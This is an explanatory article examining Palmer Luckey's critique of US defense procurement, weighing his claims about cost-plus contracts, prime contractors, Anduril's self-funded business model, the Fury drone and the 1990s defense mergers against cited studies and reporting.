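# Palmer Luckey's critique of US defense procurement and the traditional defense contractors

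## What does Luckey say is wrong with how the United States buys weapons?

Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril Industries in 2017, argues that the way the United States pays for weapons makes them slow to arrive, expensive and scarce. He comes from Long Beach, California, built virtual reality headsets as a teenager, and sold his first company, Oculus, to Facebook in 2014, when he was 21. Facebook later fired him. He attributes this to a $9,000 donation to "the wrong political candidate", but Voices of VR's *Palmer Luckey on Past, Present, Future of XR*, drawing on a book by Blake Harris, says the money went to Nimble America, a pro-Trump non-profit. He started Anduril with four co-founders, according to Contrary Research, and by May 2026 it employed about 7,000 people. It makes surveillance towers, drones, uncrewed submarines, headsets for soldiers, an uncrewed Air Force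 jet called Fury, and Lattice, the AI software central to its products.

Luckey's complaint about procurement predates Anduril. Before Oculus, he worked at an Army-funded research center on Bravemind, a program that used virtual reality to treat veterans with post-traumatic stress. He told the Hoover Institution (2026), a think tank at Stanford, that he first saw there how the military buys things, and was struck that "you made more money if it took you longer". Nobody around him, in universities or in industry, seemed interested in halving prices. He thinks they were responding sensibly to the way the government paid them.

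The companies Luckey criticizes are mostly the prime contractors, or primes, which contract directly with the Pentagon for a whole weapon system. The term usually refers to Lockheed Martin, RTX, Boeing, Northrop Grumman and General Dynamics. According to Contrary Research's *Modernizing the Defense Department*, the Pentagon spent $313 billion with Lockheed Martin, $145 billion with RTX and $115 billion with Boeing from 2020 to 2024. Based on the same source's totals, those three companies received about a quarter of all Pentagon spending on contractors.

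Under a cost-plus contract, the government repays the contractor's allowable costs, usually up to a limit, and adds a fee as profit, so the government bears most of the risk of overruns. Such contracts exist because the cost of a truly new weapon is hard to predict. Under a fixed-price contract, the government pays an agreed price whatever the work costs, and the contractor keeps any savings and pays for any overrun. Anduril's March 2026 Army contract is fixed-price and could reach $20 billion, according to Built In's *Anduril’s AI-Powered Weapons Could Change Warfare Forever* (2026). *A turning point at the Pentagon* (Mathews, 2026) reported that the Army does not have to spend the full amount.

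Fixed-price contracts can also go wrong. Boeing agreed to one for the KC-46A refueling aircraft and had to pay for the overruns itself. In October 2020 Ellen Lord, then the Pentagon's top buyer, told a Senate hearing that the type of contract was the root cause of the aircraft's problems. BATTLESPACE Updates' *NEWS IN BRIEF* (2020) carried her remarks, along with an outside expert's view that paying for overruns gave Boeing less reason to improve.

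### The fee that shrinks when costs fall

Luckey mainly argues that cost-plus contracts penalize whoever saves time or money. He was already saying this at a Starburst Accelerator event on September 30, probably in 2020, judging by the products Anduril was then selling. He said there that cost-plus very rarely rewards the right behavior and often penalizes people who find ways to cut timelines. Janes' *Anduril's Luckey seeks to break the Pentagon's cost-plus contracting model* reports that he thought cost-plus was especially unsuited to computer vision, networking and artificial intelligence.

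His favorite comparison is home renovation, where cost-plus contracts are also common. The job drags on, the general contractor encourages the subcontractors to raise their prices, and the customer pays "a bigger 6% on top". He told the Hoover Institution that a weapons contractor that redesigns a $6 million item to cost $3 million is "literally just losing money".

Luckey gave the 6% fee and the $6 million cost in separate answers, but combining them gives a fee of $360,000. After the redesign cuts the cost to $3 million, the fee falls to $180,000. The contractor doesn't lose money, since the government still repays all its costs, but its engineers' difficult and useful work has halved its profit.

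Read literally, though, this contract would be illegal, because US law bars the military from paying a fee set as a percentage of whatever the contractor ends up spending. In many cost-plus contracts, the two sides instead estimate the cost at the start and agree on a fee in dollars, which does not change if the estimate turns out wrong. *Rethinking Contracting Norms for a Modern Defense Industrial Base*, an essay in a newsletter on defense acquisition, gives the limit on the fee as 15% for a cost contract.

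The same redesign looks quite different depending on which arrangement applies:

| How the government pays | Profit if the item costs $6 million | Profit if it costs $3 million |
|---|---|---|
| 6% of actual cost (illegal) | $360,000 | $180,000 |
| Costs plus a fee fixed at $360,000 | $360,000 | $360,000 |
| Fixed price of $6.36 million | $360,000 | $3,360,000 |

With a fixed fee, the contractor neither gains nor loses by saving the government $3 million. The fee also stays at $360,000 if the item overruns and costs $9 million. Some cost-plus contracts raise the fee when costs come in below a target, which gives the contractor a share of the savings.

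Luckey is mostly wrong about a single ordinary contract. But companies care about more than one contract, and later ones can recreate the incentive he describes.

Suppose the government likes the item and orders ten more. It will negotiate the new fee against a new estimate, and the best evidence for that estimate is what the last one cost. If the contractor left the design alone, the estimate is $60 million and a 6% fee comes to $3.6 million. If it did the redesign, the estimate is $30 million and the fee is $1.8 million. The company kept its $360,000 on the first item and gave up $1.8 million on the next ten. (This assumes the government buys the same number either way. If it spent its savings on twenty items instead of ten, the contractor would be back where it started.)

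Changes to the work have a similar effect. When the Pentagon adds $1 million of new requirements halfway through, the contractor can negotiate a fee on the addition, perhaps $60,000, so its profit grows as the requirements do. The first fee depends on the first cost estimate, which gives a company a reason to estimate high. Competition limits this while several companies are bidding, because a high estimate can lose the award, but it does much less once only one company knows how to build the weapon.

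Luckey's point about staffing may be the stronger part of his case, and rules about percentages don't address it. A cost-plus contract pays the salaries of the people working on it. If the contractor finishes a year early, those people have no contract to charge their time to, and the contractor has to find them new work or let them go. Luckey says that when Anduril delivers a year ahead of schedule, "I don't have to fire half my team", because the company has saved its own money and can move them to another product.

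Luckey's claim that a contractor loses money by cutting costs is therefore too strong for one contract, but much closer to right for a long program with a single supplier. This incentive is at most part of the reason procurement is slow and costly, since mergers and the government's own habits also contribute.

### Dividends before capability

Luckey's second criticism is of how the primes use their profits. In his TED talk *The AI Arsenal That Could Stop World War III*, Luckey (2025) accused the biggest contractors of "prioritizing shareholder dividends over advanced capability". A year later, he told the Hoover Institution that the primes are "building some cool products", that he was not there to call them awful, and that he works with most of them. But he kept the substance of the complaint. By his figures, many other defense companies put only 1% to 3% of their revenue into internal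 research, with the government matching much of it, while Anduril reinvests everything.

Lockheed Martin's actions in September 2020 fit his description well. The company reportedly raised its quarterly dividend by 8.3%, to $2.60 a share, and announced another $1.3 billion of share buybacks. At the time, it was one of the main recipients of accelerated Pentagon payments meant to keep cash flowing to defense companies during the pandemic, according to a Defense News story that BATTLESPACE Updates reposted.

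The Pentagon's contract finance study, published in April 2023, supports Luckey's claim about where the money went, and its industry-wide data is stronger evidence than one company's figures for one year. The study compared 2010–2019 with the decade before. It found that defense contractors had raised the share of revenue they paid out in dividends and buybacks by 73%, while the share they spent on their own research and on capital investment had fallen.

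It is harder to say whether the payouts came at the expense of capability. A company has little reason to spend its own cash on development if its customer pays for it, or to build a bigger missile factory if it has no order for more missiles. In both cases the spare cash goes to shareholders. The dividends may be a result of how the Pentagon buys more than a separate fault of the prime contractors, and stopping them would leave the companies with more cash but no more reason to invest it.

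President Trump acted on the payouts anyway. On January 7, 2026, he signed an executive order telling the Pentagon to identify contractors that were underperforming while buying back shares or making other payouts to shareholders. The order also called for future contracts to forbid such payouts during periods of underperformance. Contractors that deliver on time can still pay their shareholders.

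### Weapons too intricate to mass-produce

Luckey's third claim, made in the TED talk, is that the industry has spent decades "handcrafting exquisite, almost impossible-to-build weapons". The trade uses "exquisite" for a system that performs superbly but that factories can build only slowly and in small numbers. Luckey contrasted this with the Second World War, when Ford produced a B-24 bomber every 63 minutes.

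Luckey draws his modern evidence from the war in Ukraine. In *I Saw the Future of War* (2025), a speech to students in Taiwan, he argued that success in battle now depends more on applying new technology in the largest numbers than on having the "shiniest" weapon. He pointed to drones costing a few thousand dollars each that struck airfields deep inside Russia, and to the sea drones that forced Russia to pull back its Black Sea Fleet. On The a16z Show's *Palmer Luckey on Hardware, Building, and the Next Frontiers of Innovation* (2026), a podcast from a venture capital firm that has invested in Anduril, he said that Anduril had predicted in its first pitch deck a move toward cheaper systems that a country can manufacture fast enough to matter during the war it is fighting.

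During that conversation, an audience member from Ukraine said that people in the defense industry there find Anduril's products very expensive. Luckey more or less agreed. A small attack drone that costs $900 with Chinese parts would cost him $2,000, he said, because the US government forbids him to use those parts and China has sanctioned his company. Washington also requires some munitions to have an approved navigation system and tamper protection that keeps the Ukrainians from modifying them.

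This is a fair defense of Anduril, but it complicates his case against the primes. Anduril spends its own money and has every reason to keep costs down, yet its drone still costs more than twice as much as the competition. The difference comes from rules that apply to every American supplier, and none of it comes from cost-plus contracts.

Luckey makes a similar criticism of artillery shell production, aimed at the government as the buyer. The government owns the plants and leases them to operators, and Luckey says it tells would-be competitors that a new private factory would be a waste of investment. He would rather it promised a contract to the first company that builds a plant with private capital and reaches a set price and scale. Marc Knez made a related point on the Chicago Booth Review podcast *Can Anduril Disrupt the US Defense Industry?* He declined to bash the industry, but said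 defense contracting isn't set up for someone to come in with a cheap solution that uses minimal technology and is good enough.

### Behind on AI, and out of missiles in eight days

Luckey says this has two consequences, the first of which is that the military has fallen behind in artificial intelligence. He told the TED audience that a Tesla has better AI than any US aircraft, that a Roomba has better autonomy than most of the Pentagon's weapons, and that Snapchat's filters use better computer vision than the most advanced military sensors. His explanation is that if officials don't believe a technology is possible, they are probably not paying anyone to develop it. For that reason, Janes reports, he advises defense entrepreneurs to build things the Pentagon doesn't know it needs.

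Luckey offered no measurements to support these comparisons. A few minutes later, when the interviewer asked about killer robots, he pointed out that the military has had autonomous weapons for decades, and that the Navy's Aegis destroyers can lock on and fire at targets with no human involved. That could be consistent with his comparisons, since an old system can be autonomous without being sophisticated, but it makes the Roomba comparison hard to take at face value.

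Luckey illustrates the second consequence in the talk's opening scene, in which China invades Taiwan, the United States uses up its precision munitions "in a mere eight days", and the island falls within weeks. He gives no source for the eight days. Sourcery's *The Anduril Thesis*, an investors' newsletter, says about 11 days, also without a source.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, published better-documented war games in January 2023. In them, the United States ran out of long-range anti-ship missiles within about a week. That is close to Luckey's number, but it applies to one scarce kind of missile, not the whole precision arsenal. In most of the games, American forces kept fighting with other weapons and Taiwan survived as a self-governing island, with terrible losses of ships, aircraft and lives. The games support Luckey's claim of a shortage,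 but their results were much less bleak than his account, in which the whole arsenal runs out in eight days and Taiwan then falls.

Luckey has an obvious financial interest in the bleaker version. When the Hoover Institution interviewer raised fears about AI weapons, Luckey told people who didn't trust him to take what he says "with a pound of salt", because he is "the guy making billions of dollars". Asked whether a proposed $1.5 trillion Pentagon budget was too large, he said he couldn't say so because he might then get less of it.

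However, he does not think new weapons can fix the shortage quickly. By May 2026 he was describing American munitions stockpiles as freshly depleted, and he wanted the Pentagon to refill them with weapons already in service. These include the Tomahawk cruise missile, a decades-old design that he would like someone to replace with one that is easier to manufacture. The Navy's launchers fit the Tomahawk, and American and Japanese crews know how to use it. He said a cheaper successor would take a few years to build and field, and then people would have to learn to use it and find all the bugs.

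## How does a company that funds its own weapons work, and where does the model stop?

Luckey calls Anduril a "defense product company", meaning that it decides what to build, pays for the development and then sells the finished weapon to the government. Most makers of consumer goods work this way. In the traditional weapons business, the Pentagon writes down what it wants, asks companies for proposals and pays the winner to develop it. Luckey and Trae Stephens, now Anduril's executive chairman, discussed the product-company approach for several years before they founded Anduril. According to Arena's *Trae Stephens on Rebuilding the American Arsenal*, they were inspired by the fictional arms company in *Iron Man*.

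A company that spends its own money on weapons starts by guessing what the military will want, and it can decide that something isn't worth attempting yet. Stephens told Arena that most people expected Anduril to make headsets for soldiers from the beginning, given Luckey's background, but Luckey held off because he thought the physics wasn't ready. Anduril took over Microsoft's troubled Army headset program only years later. A contractor on cost-plus terms has less reason to be choosy, since the government pays for the attempt.

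The company pays for development with money from investors and earlier products, and loses that money if the weapon fails or nobody orders it. To win an order, it has to show a buyer something that works. Luckey told the Hoover Institution that Anduril has one showroom for its public products and another that only the government can enter, and that it sends employees to war zones to improve its systems on the spot. The company sells the product at a fixed price, keeps any savings from manufacturing and puts them into the next product.

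There is decent evidence that letting companies choose what to develop helps. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje, Van Reenen and colleagues, 2021) examines Air Force research awards to small businesses. Some competitions asked for a particular technology, while others let firms propose anything the Air Force might find useful. The study compares firms that scored just high enough to win with firms that just missed, since the two groups should otherwise be similar. Winning an open competition made a firm more likely to raise venture capital, file patents and win military contracts outside the small-business program. Winning a competition on a specified topic had no such effects, though it did help firms win more small-business awards. The Air Force paid for the research in both kinds of competition, so the study doesn't test the other half of Luckey's model, in which companies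 pay for development themselves.

### What a million dollars of savings is worth

Suppose Anduril sells an item for $5 million and spends $4 million making it, for a profit of $1 million. If its engineers cut the cost to $3 million, the profit doubles to $2 million. If the cost rises to $6 million, Anduril loses $1 million on each one. This gives the company a much stronger reason to save money than a cost-plus contract would.

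But the government pays $5 million in all three cases. Taxpayers gain from the redesign only if the price later comes down, either because a competitor undercuts it or because the Pentagon bargains harder on the next order. *Anduril says Wall Street is next* (Salley, 2026) reports that Anduril's chief business officer, Matt Steckman, is pressing the Pentagon to split major orders among competing suppliers. That would suit a newcomer that wants a bigger share of the budget, but it would also make the public more likely to see some of the savings.

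The example leaves out development costs, which the company has to recover from its sales. If the item cost $200 million to develop, Anduril needs 200 sales to break even at the original profit and 100 after the redesign. If the Pentagon buys only 50, Anduril loses $100 million even after the redesign. So the model depends heavily on sales volume, and for many weapons a single customer decides how many to buy.

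### A 40% margin at a tenth of the price

In the same May 2026 interview, Luckey said Anduril's most mature products earn a profit margin of about 40% while selling for a tenth of what competitors charge. He added that Anduril makes more money than those competitors, both in dollars and as a percentage.

If a rival charges $1,000,000, Anduril charges $100,000 and earns $40,000. The rival earns less than that only if its margin is below 4%. Luckey's example of a cost-plus fee was 6% of cost, or about $57,000 on a million-dollar item. Sacra's *Anduril*, a profile for investors, gives 8–10% as the industry's standard margin, or $80,000 to $100,000. On these figures, Anduril earns less per item and has to sell 1.4 to 2.5 times as many to match the rival's profit.

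The claim makes more sense if profit is measured per dollar of the customer's budget. If the Pentagon spends its million dollars with Anduril, it gets ten items and Anduril earns $400,000. That may be what Luckey meant, and a customer offered something at a tenth of the price might buy more of it. But he didn't name the products or the competitors, and the comparison is useful only if the cheaper item does the same job. The 40% figure is also hard to verify. Anduril hopes to sell shares to the public within two years, but Salley found in November 2026 that it had filed no registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission, so there are no public accounts to check the figure against.

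### "100% of our revenue"

Luckey also told the Hoover Institution that Anduril puts "100% of our revenue" into research and development. His own figures show that this can't be literally true. Anduril has to pay for the metal, electronics and factory labor that go into its products.

The company's forecasts show roughly how far off the claim is. According to The Information's *Anduril Forecasts More Than $4 Billion in Sales, $1 Billion in Losses*, Anduril told prospective investors that it expected 2026 revenue of about $4.3 billion and an operating loss of $1.2 billion, which implies operating costs of $5.5 billion. If research took $4.3 billion of this, Anduril would have $1.2 billion left to manufacture everything it sold and run the company. Even if every product earned the 40% margin of the mature ones, production would take 60% of revenue, or about $2.6 billion. That would leave at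 most $2.9 billion for research, about two-thirds of revenue.

Luckey probably means that Anduril pays no dividends and reinvests whatever is left after making its products. He said as much a few minutes later, when he described putting the 40% into products that won't earn money for years. Some of that money goes into factories, which most people wouldn't call research.

His figure of 1% to 3% for other defense companies is better supported. In its annual report for 2024, Lockheed Martin reported spending about $1.6 billion on its own research, or 2.3% of its roughly $71 billion in sales. RTX's share was closer to 4%, but that includes research on airliner engines. The industry calls this spending independent research and development (IR&D), meaning research that a contractor chooses and pays for itself. Contractors can recover part of the cost through the overhead they charge to government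 contracts, which is presumably what Luckey means by the government matching it.

Anduril almost certainly puts a far larger share of its revenue into research than the primes do. But the primes also do a great deal of research that the Pentagon pays for directly under development contracts. If Anduril's products sell, the Pentagon ends up paying for their development too, through the price. The important difference is that Anduril's investors, rather than taxpayers, lose money on the products that fail.

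Those investors are currently covering large losses, even as revenue grows. Anduril's revenue roughly doubled to $1 billion in 2024 (Fortune, 2025) and doubled again to $2.2 billion in 2025, according to Washington Technology's *Anduril hauls in $5B for Series H round* (2026). The projected 2026 loss is nearly 50% larger than the 2025 loss, which implies that Anduril lost a little over $800 million in 2025. The Information reported that the company doesn't expect a profit until 2030, even before counting interest, taxes and wear on its equipment.

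Luckey says he isn't worried about Anduril's lack of profit, because "at any moment I could be making money". That may be true if he cut research enough, but then the company would stop producing the new weapons that justify its valuation. He compares Anduril to Amazon, whose investors accepted years without profit because it was growing, and thinks he can continue without profit for at least another four or five years.

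Investors have agreed so far, putting in $5 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of $61 billion. *Anduril tender values the company at $90bn, up from $61bn in May* (Dina, 2026) reported that by October employees could sell their shares at a price that valued the company at about $90 billion. That sale pays the employees and brings Anduril no new money. The primes could not easily copy this, because their shareholders expect profits and dividends now and would be unlikely to accept losses until 2030.

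### Fury

Luckey's main evidence that the model works for large weapons is Fury, designated FQ-44, which Anduril entered in the Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) program. CCAs are uncrewed jets that fly alongside crewed fighters. Stephens says a pilot can send one ahead to find and shoot at a target before bringing a much more expensive aircraft within range of the enemy.

Luckey said Anduril beat Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman because it had put $900 million of its own money into developing the Fury aircraft and building the factory. He said Fury went from contract to first flight in 556 days. He called this the fastest new fighter program ever, but then said one from the Korean War might have been as fast.

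However, Fury is older than the contract. Blue Force Technologies, a small North Carolina company that Anduril bought in 2023, began designing it to play the enemy in training exercises for fighter pilots, with some funding from the Air Force Research Laboratory. In April 2024 the Air Force picked Anduril and General Atomics, a privately owned drone maker, to build prototypes. The 556 days run from then until the end of October 2025, so they leave out all the earlier design work.

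Public money was also involved before production began. Both companies built their prototypes under an Air Force award, as Aviation Week's *USAF Awards CCA Production Contracts To Anduril, General Atomics* reported.

Fury's competitor from General Atomics started from the same award and flew about two months earlier, in August 2025, though it too had a previous design to build on. Novelly (2026), in *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen*, attributed a months-long delay in Fury's first flight to Anduril's push for semi-autonomous software. In April 2026, an autopilot programming error crashed one of General Atomics' aircraft and stopped flight tests for a little over a month. Both programs were quick, so it is hard to credit Anduril's business model in particular for the speed.

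The $900 million is hard to interpret because Luckey was counting the aircraft and the factory together. SiliconANGLE's *Anduril doubles valuation to $61B in new $5B funding round* (2026) describes Arsenal-1, the Ohio plant where Anduril builds Fury, as a $900 million factory alone. Sacra also ties more than $900 million of spending to the site. If those figures are for the same money, little of it went to designing Fury. Anduril also plans to make cruise missiles and other drones at the plant. It didn't announce the Ohio site until January 2025, nine months after the Air Force chose Fury, so most of the spending on the factory can't explain that choice.

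On June 17, 2026, the Air Force awarded contracts to both companies, four months ahead of schedule. Air Force officials said in *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* that they planned to buy more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually. The contracts cover engineering and manufacturing development as well as production, so the government is paying to finish the aircraft as well as to buy it, unlike in an off-the-shelf sale.

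Novelly also reported that the Air Force had turned down an aircraft that Northrop Grumman financed itself. Northrop had taken the kind of risk Luckey says primes should take. The rejection doesn't count against his argument, because under his model companies are supposed to bear the loss when the customer doesn't want their product. But a prime's board may remember it the next time someone proposes to build an aircraft without a contract.

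Anduril still bears some of that risk. It says its production line can already deliver up to 150 aircraft a year, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Air Force awards production contracts to Anduril for drone wingmen*. At that rate it could build nearly the whole fleet planned for 2030 in one year, and it has to share the order with General Atomics. Unless the Air Force moves quickly toward 1,000 aircraft or foreign governments buy some, much of that capacity will have to go to other products or sit unused.

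The Air Force also didn't disclose how many aircraft it had ordered from each company or what it would pay. An official told Novelly in March that each CCA was coming in below the target of about a third of an F-35's cost. Shephard Media's *June drone digest* (2026) included an outside estimate of $4.5 billion for the first 150, or $30 million each, but it is based on the program's original cost target rather than the contracts. These figures aren't enough to determine whether Anduril will earn back what it spent.

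Ryan (2026) reported in *Air Force CCA Aircraft Move Into Early Production* that the first Fury built in Ohio came off the line in July. By October, Anduril had just over 300 employees in the state, and the development agency JobsOhio projects that it will have 4,008 by 2035.

### Public money in private factories

Anduril has also taken public money to build its factories. One of them, in Mississippi, makes solid rocket motors, which power many of the military's missiles and have been in short supply. The Defense Production Act lets the government pay companies to expand production needed for defense. According to an announcement carried by ASDNews, Anduril received $14.3 million under the act in December 2024 and another $43.7 million in October 2025, alongside $75 million of its own money.

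The public has therefore put up about 44% of the $133 million. The grants pay for test facilities, storage and tooling, and they helped create a third American supplier of these motors, which the Pentagon badly wanted. This is probably a good use of public money, but it means Anduril's investors weren't willing, or at least weren't asked, to pay for the whole plant, even though its product was already in demand.

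Arsenal-2, a shipyard Anduril plans to build near Baltimore, is a much larger case. The Trump administration and Anduril announced on October 6, 2026, that it would make parts for Virginia-class attack submarines. Harper (2026) reported in *White House, Anduril announce plans for new ‘software-defined’ shipyard* that Anduril would invest $3.7 billion and that the Navy had awarded it a contract worth up to $2.9 billion. The yard should begin work in 2030, and Anduril will deliver the parts to the two existing submarine builders, Electric Boat and Newport News Shipbuilding, for final assembly.

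Trump said the government would have a stake of about 40% in the shipyard (Williams, 2026, *Anduril wades into traditional shipbuilding arena with major submarine play*). Maryland is offering incentives worth up to 13% of the private investment, which would be about $480 million on $3.7 billion.

This is hardly how a defense product company works. Anduril didn't choose or design the submarine, and it has a Navy contract years before the yard can make anything. The arrangement does keep some of the discipline Luckey wants, since the Navy's payments depend on demonstrated production, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anduril to build $3.7bn Baltimore shipyard for Navy submarine parts*. Anduril is also risking more of its own money than the Navy is. But for a project this size, it wanted the customer to commit first, which the primes usually want too.

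### What nobody can build on speculation

Luckey accepts that some weapons don't suit his model. He told the Hoover Institution that he can't "scrounge together" $14 billion, build a nuclear aircraft carrier and hope the Navy buys it. If the Navy said no, he would have no other buyer, since the United States wouldn't want even its allies to have one.

The same reasoning also applies to the F-47, the Air Force's next crewed fighter. Stephens puts its development contract at $20 billion, four times what Anduril raised in May and more than the cost of the carrier that Luckey says he can't afford. Stephens doubts that the Air Force needs the F-47, and he may be right. But if it does, a company would struggle to develop it with private money.

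Luckey's second exception is nuclear weapons, which he says no company can build speculatively and then sell as cheaply as possible. His third is biodefense, because a private laboratory that developed both biological weapons and the defenses against them would profit if a weapon got out and the government needed the defense. Luckey said he would never do this, but that an entire defense industry couldn't run that way because "someone is gonna follow the incentive".

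## Did cost-plus contracts and the mergers of the 1990s cause the problem?

People who share Luckey's view of procurement often trace the problem to a dinner at the Pentagon in 1993. The Cold War was over and the defense budget was falling. Defense Secretary Les Aspin and his deputy, William Perry, invited 20 to 25 industry leaders, and Perry showed them a graph of an industry with more companies than the budget could support. He predicted that some companies would go out of business and encouraged the leaders to merge theirs. One of the guests, Norm Augustine, who ran the aerospace company Martin Marietta, named the dinner the Last Supper.

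The Pentagon offered to repay some of the contractors' restructuring costs, though it didn't tell them whom to merge with. This became known as "payoffs for layoffs", according to Mullins's *The Myths of the Last Supper* (2025). The Pentagon expected cheaper weapons in return. Project On Government Oversight's *Pentagon Acknowledges Problem of Contractor Mergers* reports that government auditors found savings as much as 85% below the estimates in some cases.

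Northrop bought Grumman in 1994, Lockheed merged with Martin Marietta in 1995, and in 1997 Boeing took over McDonnell Douglas while Raytheon bought the defense businesses of Hughes and Texas Instruments. The government ended this run of big mergers in 1998, when it blocked Lockheed Martin from merging with Northrop Grumman.

The Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022) says the number of aerospace and defense primes fell from 51 to 5. It also counts the American suppliers of particular weapons:

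| Weapon | 1990 | 1998 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical missiles | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Satellites | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Surface ships | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Tracked combat vehicles | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The second set of numbers is more useful, because the figure of 51 depends on what counts as a company. The Pentagon took that figure from a 2002 commission. *DoD Signals Increased Scrutiny of Gov Con M&A and Renewed Interest* (Inside Government Contracts, 2022) points out that it covers 1993 to 2000 and that there has been little change among the prime contractors since then.

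### Who blames the dinner

Luckey's own words about the dinner are hard to find. The closest source is WordSpike's *Palmer Luckey and the Future of American Power* (2025), a machine-written summary of his conversation with the journalist Bari Weiss. It paraphrases him as blaming the government for orchestrating consolidation after the Cold War and creating a centrally planned industry. In a 2019 interview quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Palmer Luckey talks defense industry and China* (2019), he complained that only two private companies had reached a billion-dollar valuation through defense work in 30 years, and that billionaires had founded both.

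The fullest version of the argument comes from Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the data company Palantir. He attached an essay he had published the previous October to his *Testimony Before the Senate Armed Services Committee* (Sankar, 2025). He thinks the dinner cut defense off from commercial innovation and drove out founders and inventive engineers, and that this mattered more than the reduced competition. He says that only 6% of spending on major weapons went to companies that specialized in defense before the Berlin Wall fell, and that 86% does now.

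The 1993 dinner is an odd starting point for this striking change, because two of Sankar's own examples came earlier. He says that Ford made satellites until 1990. Chrysler sold its defense division to General Dynamics in 1982. Sankar also says that defense spending was "slashed by 67%", which is roughly how far spending on new weapons fell from its mid-1980s peak. The whole defense budget fell by much less.

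Luckey told the Hoover Institution that a "national divorce" between the technology industry and national security took place in the early 2010s, and that the country had never tried one before. If he's right, the mergers of the 1990s can't be the immediate cause of the divorce, because they had finished more than a decade earlier.

### An industry already shrinking

Margaret Mullins, who advised the deputy secretary of defense under President Biden and now works at Vanderbilt University, thinks the story overstates the dinner's influence. She set out the history in her 2025 paper, then criticized Luckey, among others, in her 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay, "What Silicon Valley Gets Wrong About National Security."

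Her account starts in the 1970s and 1980s, when foreign competition was weakening American manufacturing and takeover battles were loading defense companies with debt. Reagan's military buildup hid the damage for a while. Shipyards lost their commercial customers but gained Navy orders, so by 1985 the military accounted for 93% of new construction and repair work. When the defense budget fell, these companies had little else to sell. She cites a 1989 study estimating that the number of companies supplying key defense sectors fell from 118,489 to 38,007 between 1982 and 1987. By 1989 the top four companies already had 97% of the fighter business. In 1992, a year before the dinner, the Pentagon's top buyer told executives that mergers were inevitable.

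This is convincing about suppliers, but less so about the primes. The five largest contractors' share of Pentagon contract spending stayed roughly flat from 1985 to 1993, then rose rapidly from 1994, the year after the dinner. The share rose from 21.7% in 1990 to 31.3% in 2000.

The timing doesn't prove that Perry caused the rise, since mergers were common throughout the economy in the 1990s. Mullins cites research by Nayantara Hensel, who found that defense mergers tracked mergers in the rest of the economy more closely than they tracked Pentagon spending. A later study by Ryan Brady and Victoria Greenfield concluded that the industry would have consolidated without the Pentagon's explicit approval. Mullins accepts that the Pentagon may have sped up consolidation and helped some mergers avoid antitrust challenges that were warranted. It seems that many of these companies would have merged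 anyway, though perhaps more slowly and in smaller numbers.

Mullins also explains the munitions shortage differently. After each major war the United States let its ammunition plants close or decay, then had to rebuild them for the next one. Between 1990 and 2001, government ammunition facilities fell from 28 to 13 and contractor-run ones from 163 to 69. Companies also adopted just-in-time manufacturing, which saves money by keeping few spare parts. Neither a cost-plus nor a fixed-price contract normally pays a company to keep an idle production line ready for a war, so companies don't keep one. She and Luckey agree more here than her essay suggests, since both think the industry did what the government paid it to do.

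### What the mergers did to contracts

*The impact of industry consolidation on government procurement* (Carril and Duggan, 2020) offers the best evidence on what the mergers changed. It uses records of 4.3 million contract actions from 1985 to 2001, sorted into 97 markets such as guided missiles, ships and research.

Comparing concentrated markets with competitive ones would be misleading, because a company might dominate a market by having a better product, and the Pentagon might skip the bidding for the same reason. Carril and Duggan instead compared markets that the same merger affected differently. Before they merged, Martin Marietta had about 21% of the weapons market and Lockheed had 0.02%, so combining them changed almost nothing there. In guided missiles, Lockheed had about 22% and Martin Marietta about 5%, so the merger removed a real competitor. If mergers affect how the Pentagon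 buys, its contracts should change more in missiles than in weapons.

Their measure of concentration is the sum of the squares of every company's market share. Two companies with 10% each contribute 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. After they merge, the combined company contributes 0.2² = 0.04, so concentration rises by 0.02. Carril and Duggan estimate that a merger of this size had the following effects:

- The share of money awarded without competition, or after only one bid, rose by about 7 percentage points, from an average of 42%.
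- The share of money in cost-plus contracts rose by about 5 points, from an average of 15%.

Uncompeted awards didn't rise in the markets that the blocked merger of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman would have affected most, which suggests that the completed mergers caused the rise elsewhere. The cost-plus result is less certain. Allowing goods, services and research to follow separate trends reduced the estimated effect to about 4 points and made it only borderline significant.

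Cost-plus contracts and mergers may not be separate causes, because the mergers may have led to some of the cost-plus contracting that Luckey objects to. When several companies can build a missile, the Pentagon can make them compete on price. If only one company is left, the Pentagon has less to compare its offer with, and paying the company's costs may seem safer than accepting whatever fixed price it names.

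The study supports Luckey less on price. Spending fell in the markets most affected by the mergers, relative to other markets, and the cost of major weapon programs didn't rise significantly more at companies that merged than at those that hadn't. Carril and Duggan think the Pentagon's power as the main customer, and often the only one, kept the merged companies from charging more. The Pentagon's 2022 report also says studies haven't found a strong link between consolidation and program prices.

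However, the study's data end in 2001, only four years after the Boeing and Raytheon deals, and a weapon program can easily last longer than that. If the mergers made companies slower or less inventive, most of the harm would have appeared later, and would have included weapons that nobody proposed. The study is good evidence against an immediate jump in prices, but it can't show whether the country would have better weapons today if more of the companies had survived.

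### Anduril's nine acquisitions

Mullins points out that Anduril has bought nine companies since 2017 and that its executives justify this with the same arguments the primes used in the 1980s and 1990s.

Dustin Walker, a policy director at Anduril, had answered a similar criticism seven months earlier. In *Giants and the Myth of America’s New Defense Consolidation* (Walker, 2025), he argued that the old mergers shrank an industry to fit a falling budget, while the new ones create companies big enough to challenge the primes. His main example is Blue Force Technologies, the small company that started designing Fury. He says that when Anduril bought it, the country gained an aircraft maker that could beat Boeing and Lockheed Martin, rather than losing one. Blue Force and two other companies that critics had named brought Anduril only 151 employees between them. He also says that all the new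 defense technology companies together received less than 1% of Pentagon contract awards, against more than 33% for the top five primes.

Carril and Duggan's measure supports Walker here. If Anduril buys a company with almost no sales, concentration barely changes, just as it barely changed when Lockheed and Martin Marietta combined their weapons businesses. But the measure counts only current sales, so it misses the harm when a large company buys a small one that would have become its rival, which is the usual worry about acquisitions in the technology industry. Walker also reassured readers that Anduril was worth only a quarter as much as Lockheed Martin. That comparison is now out of date, because Anduril's valuation rose from $30.5 billion in 2025 to $61 billion in May 2026, and October's employee share sale put it at about $90 billion.

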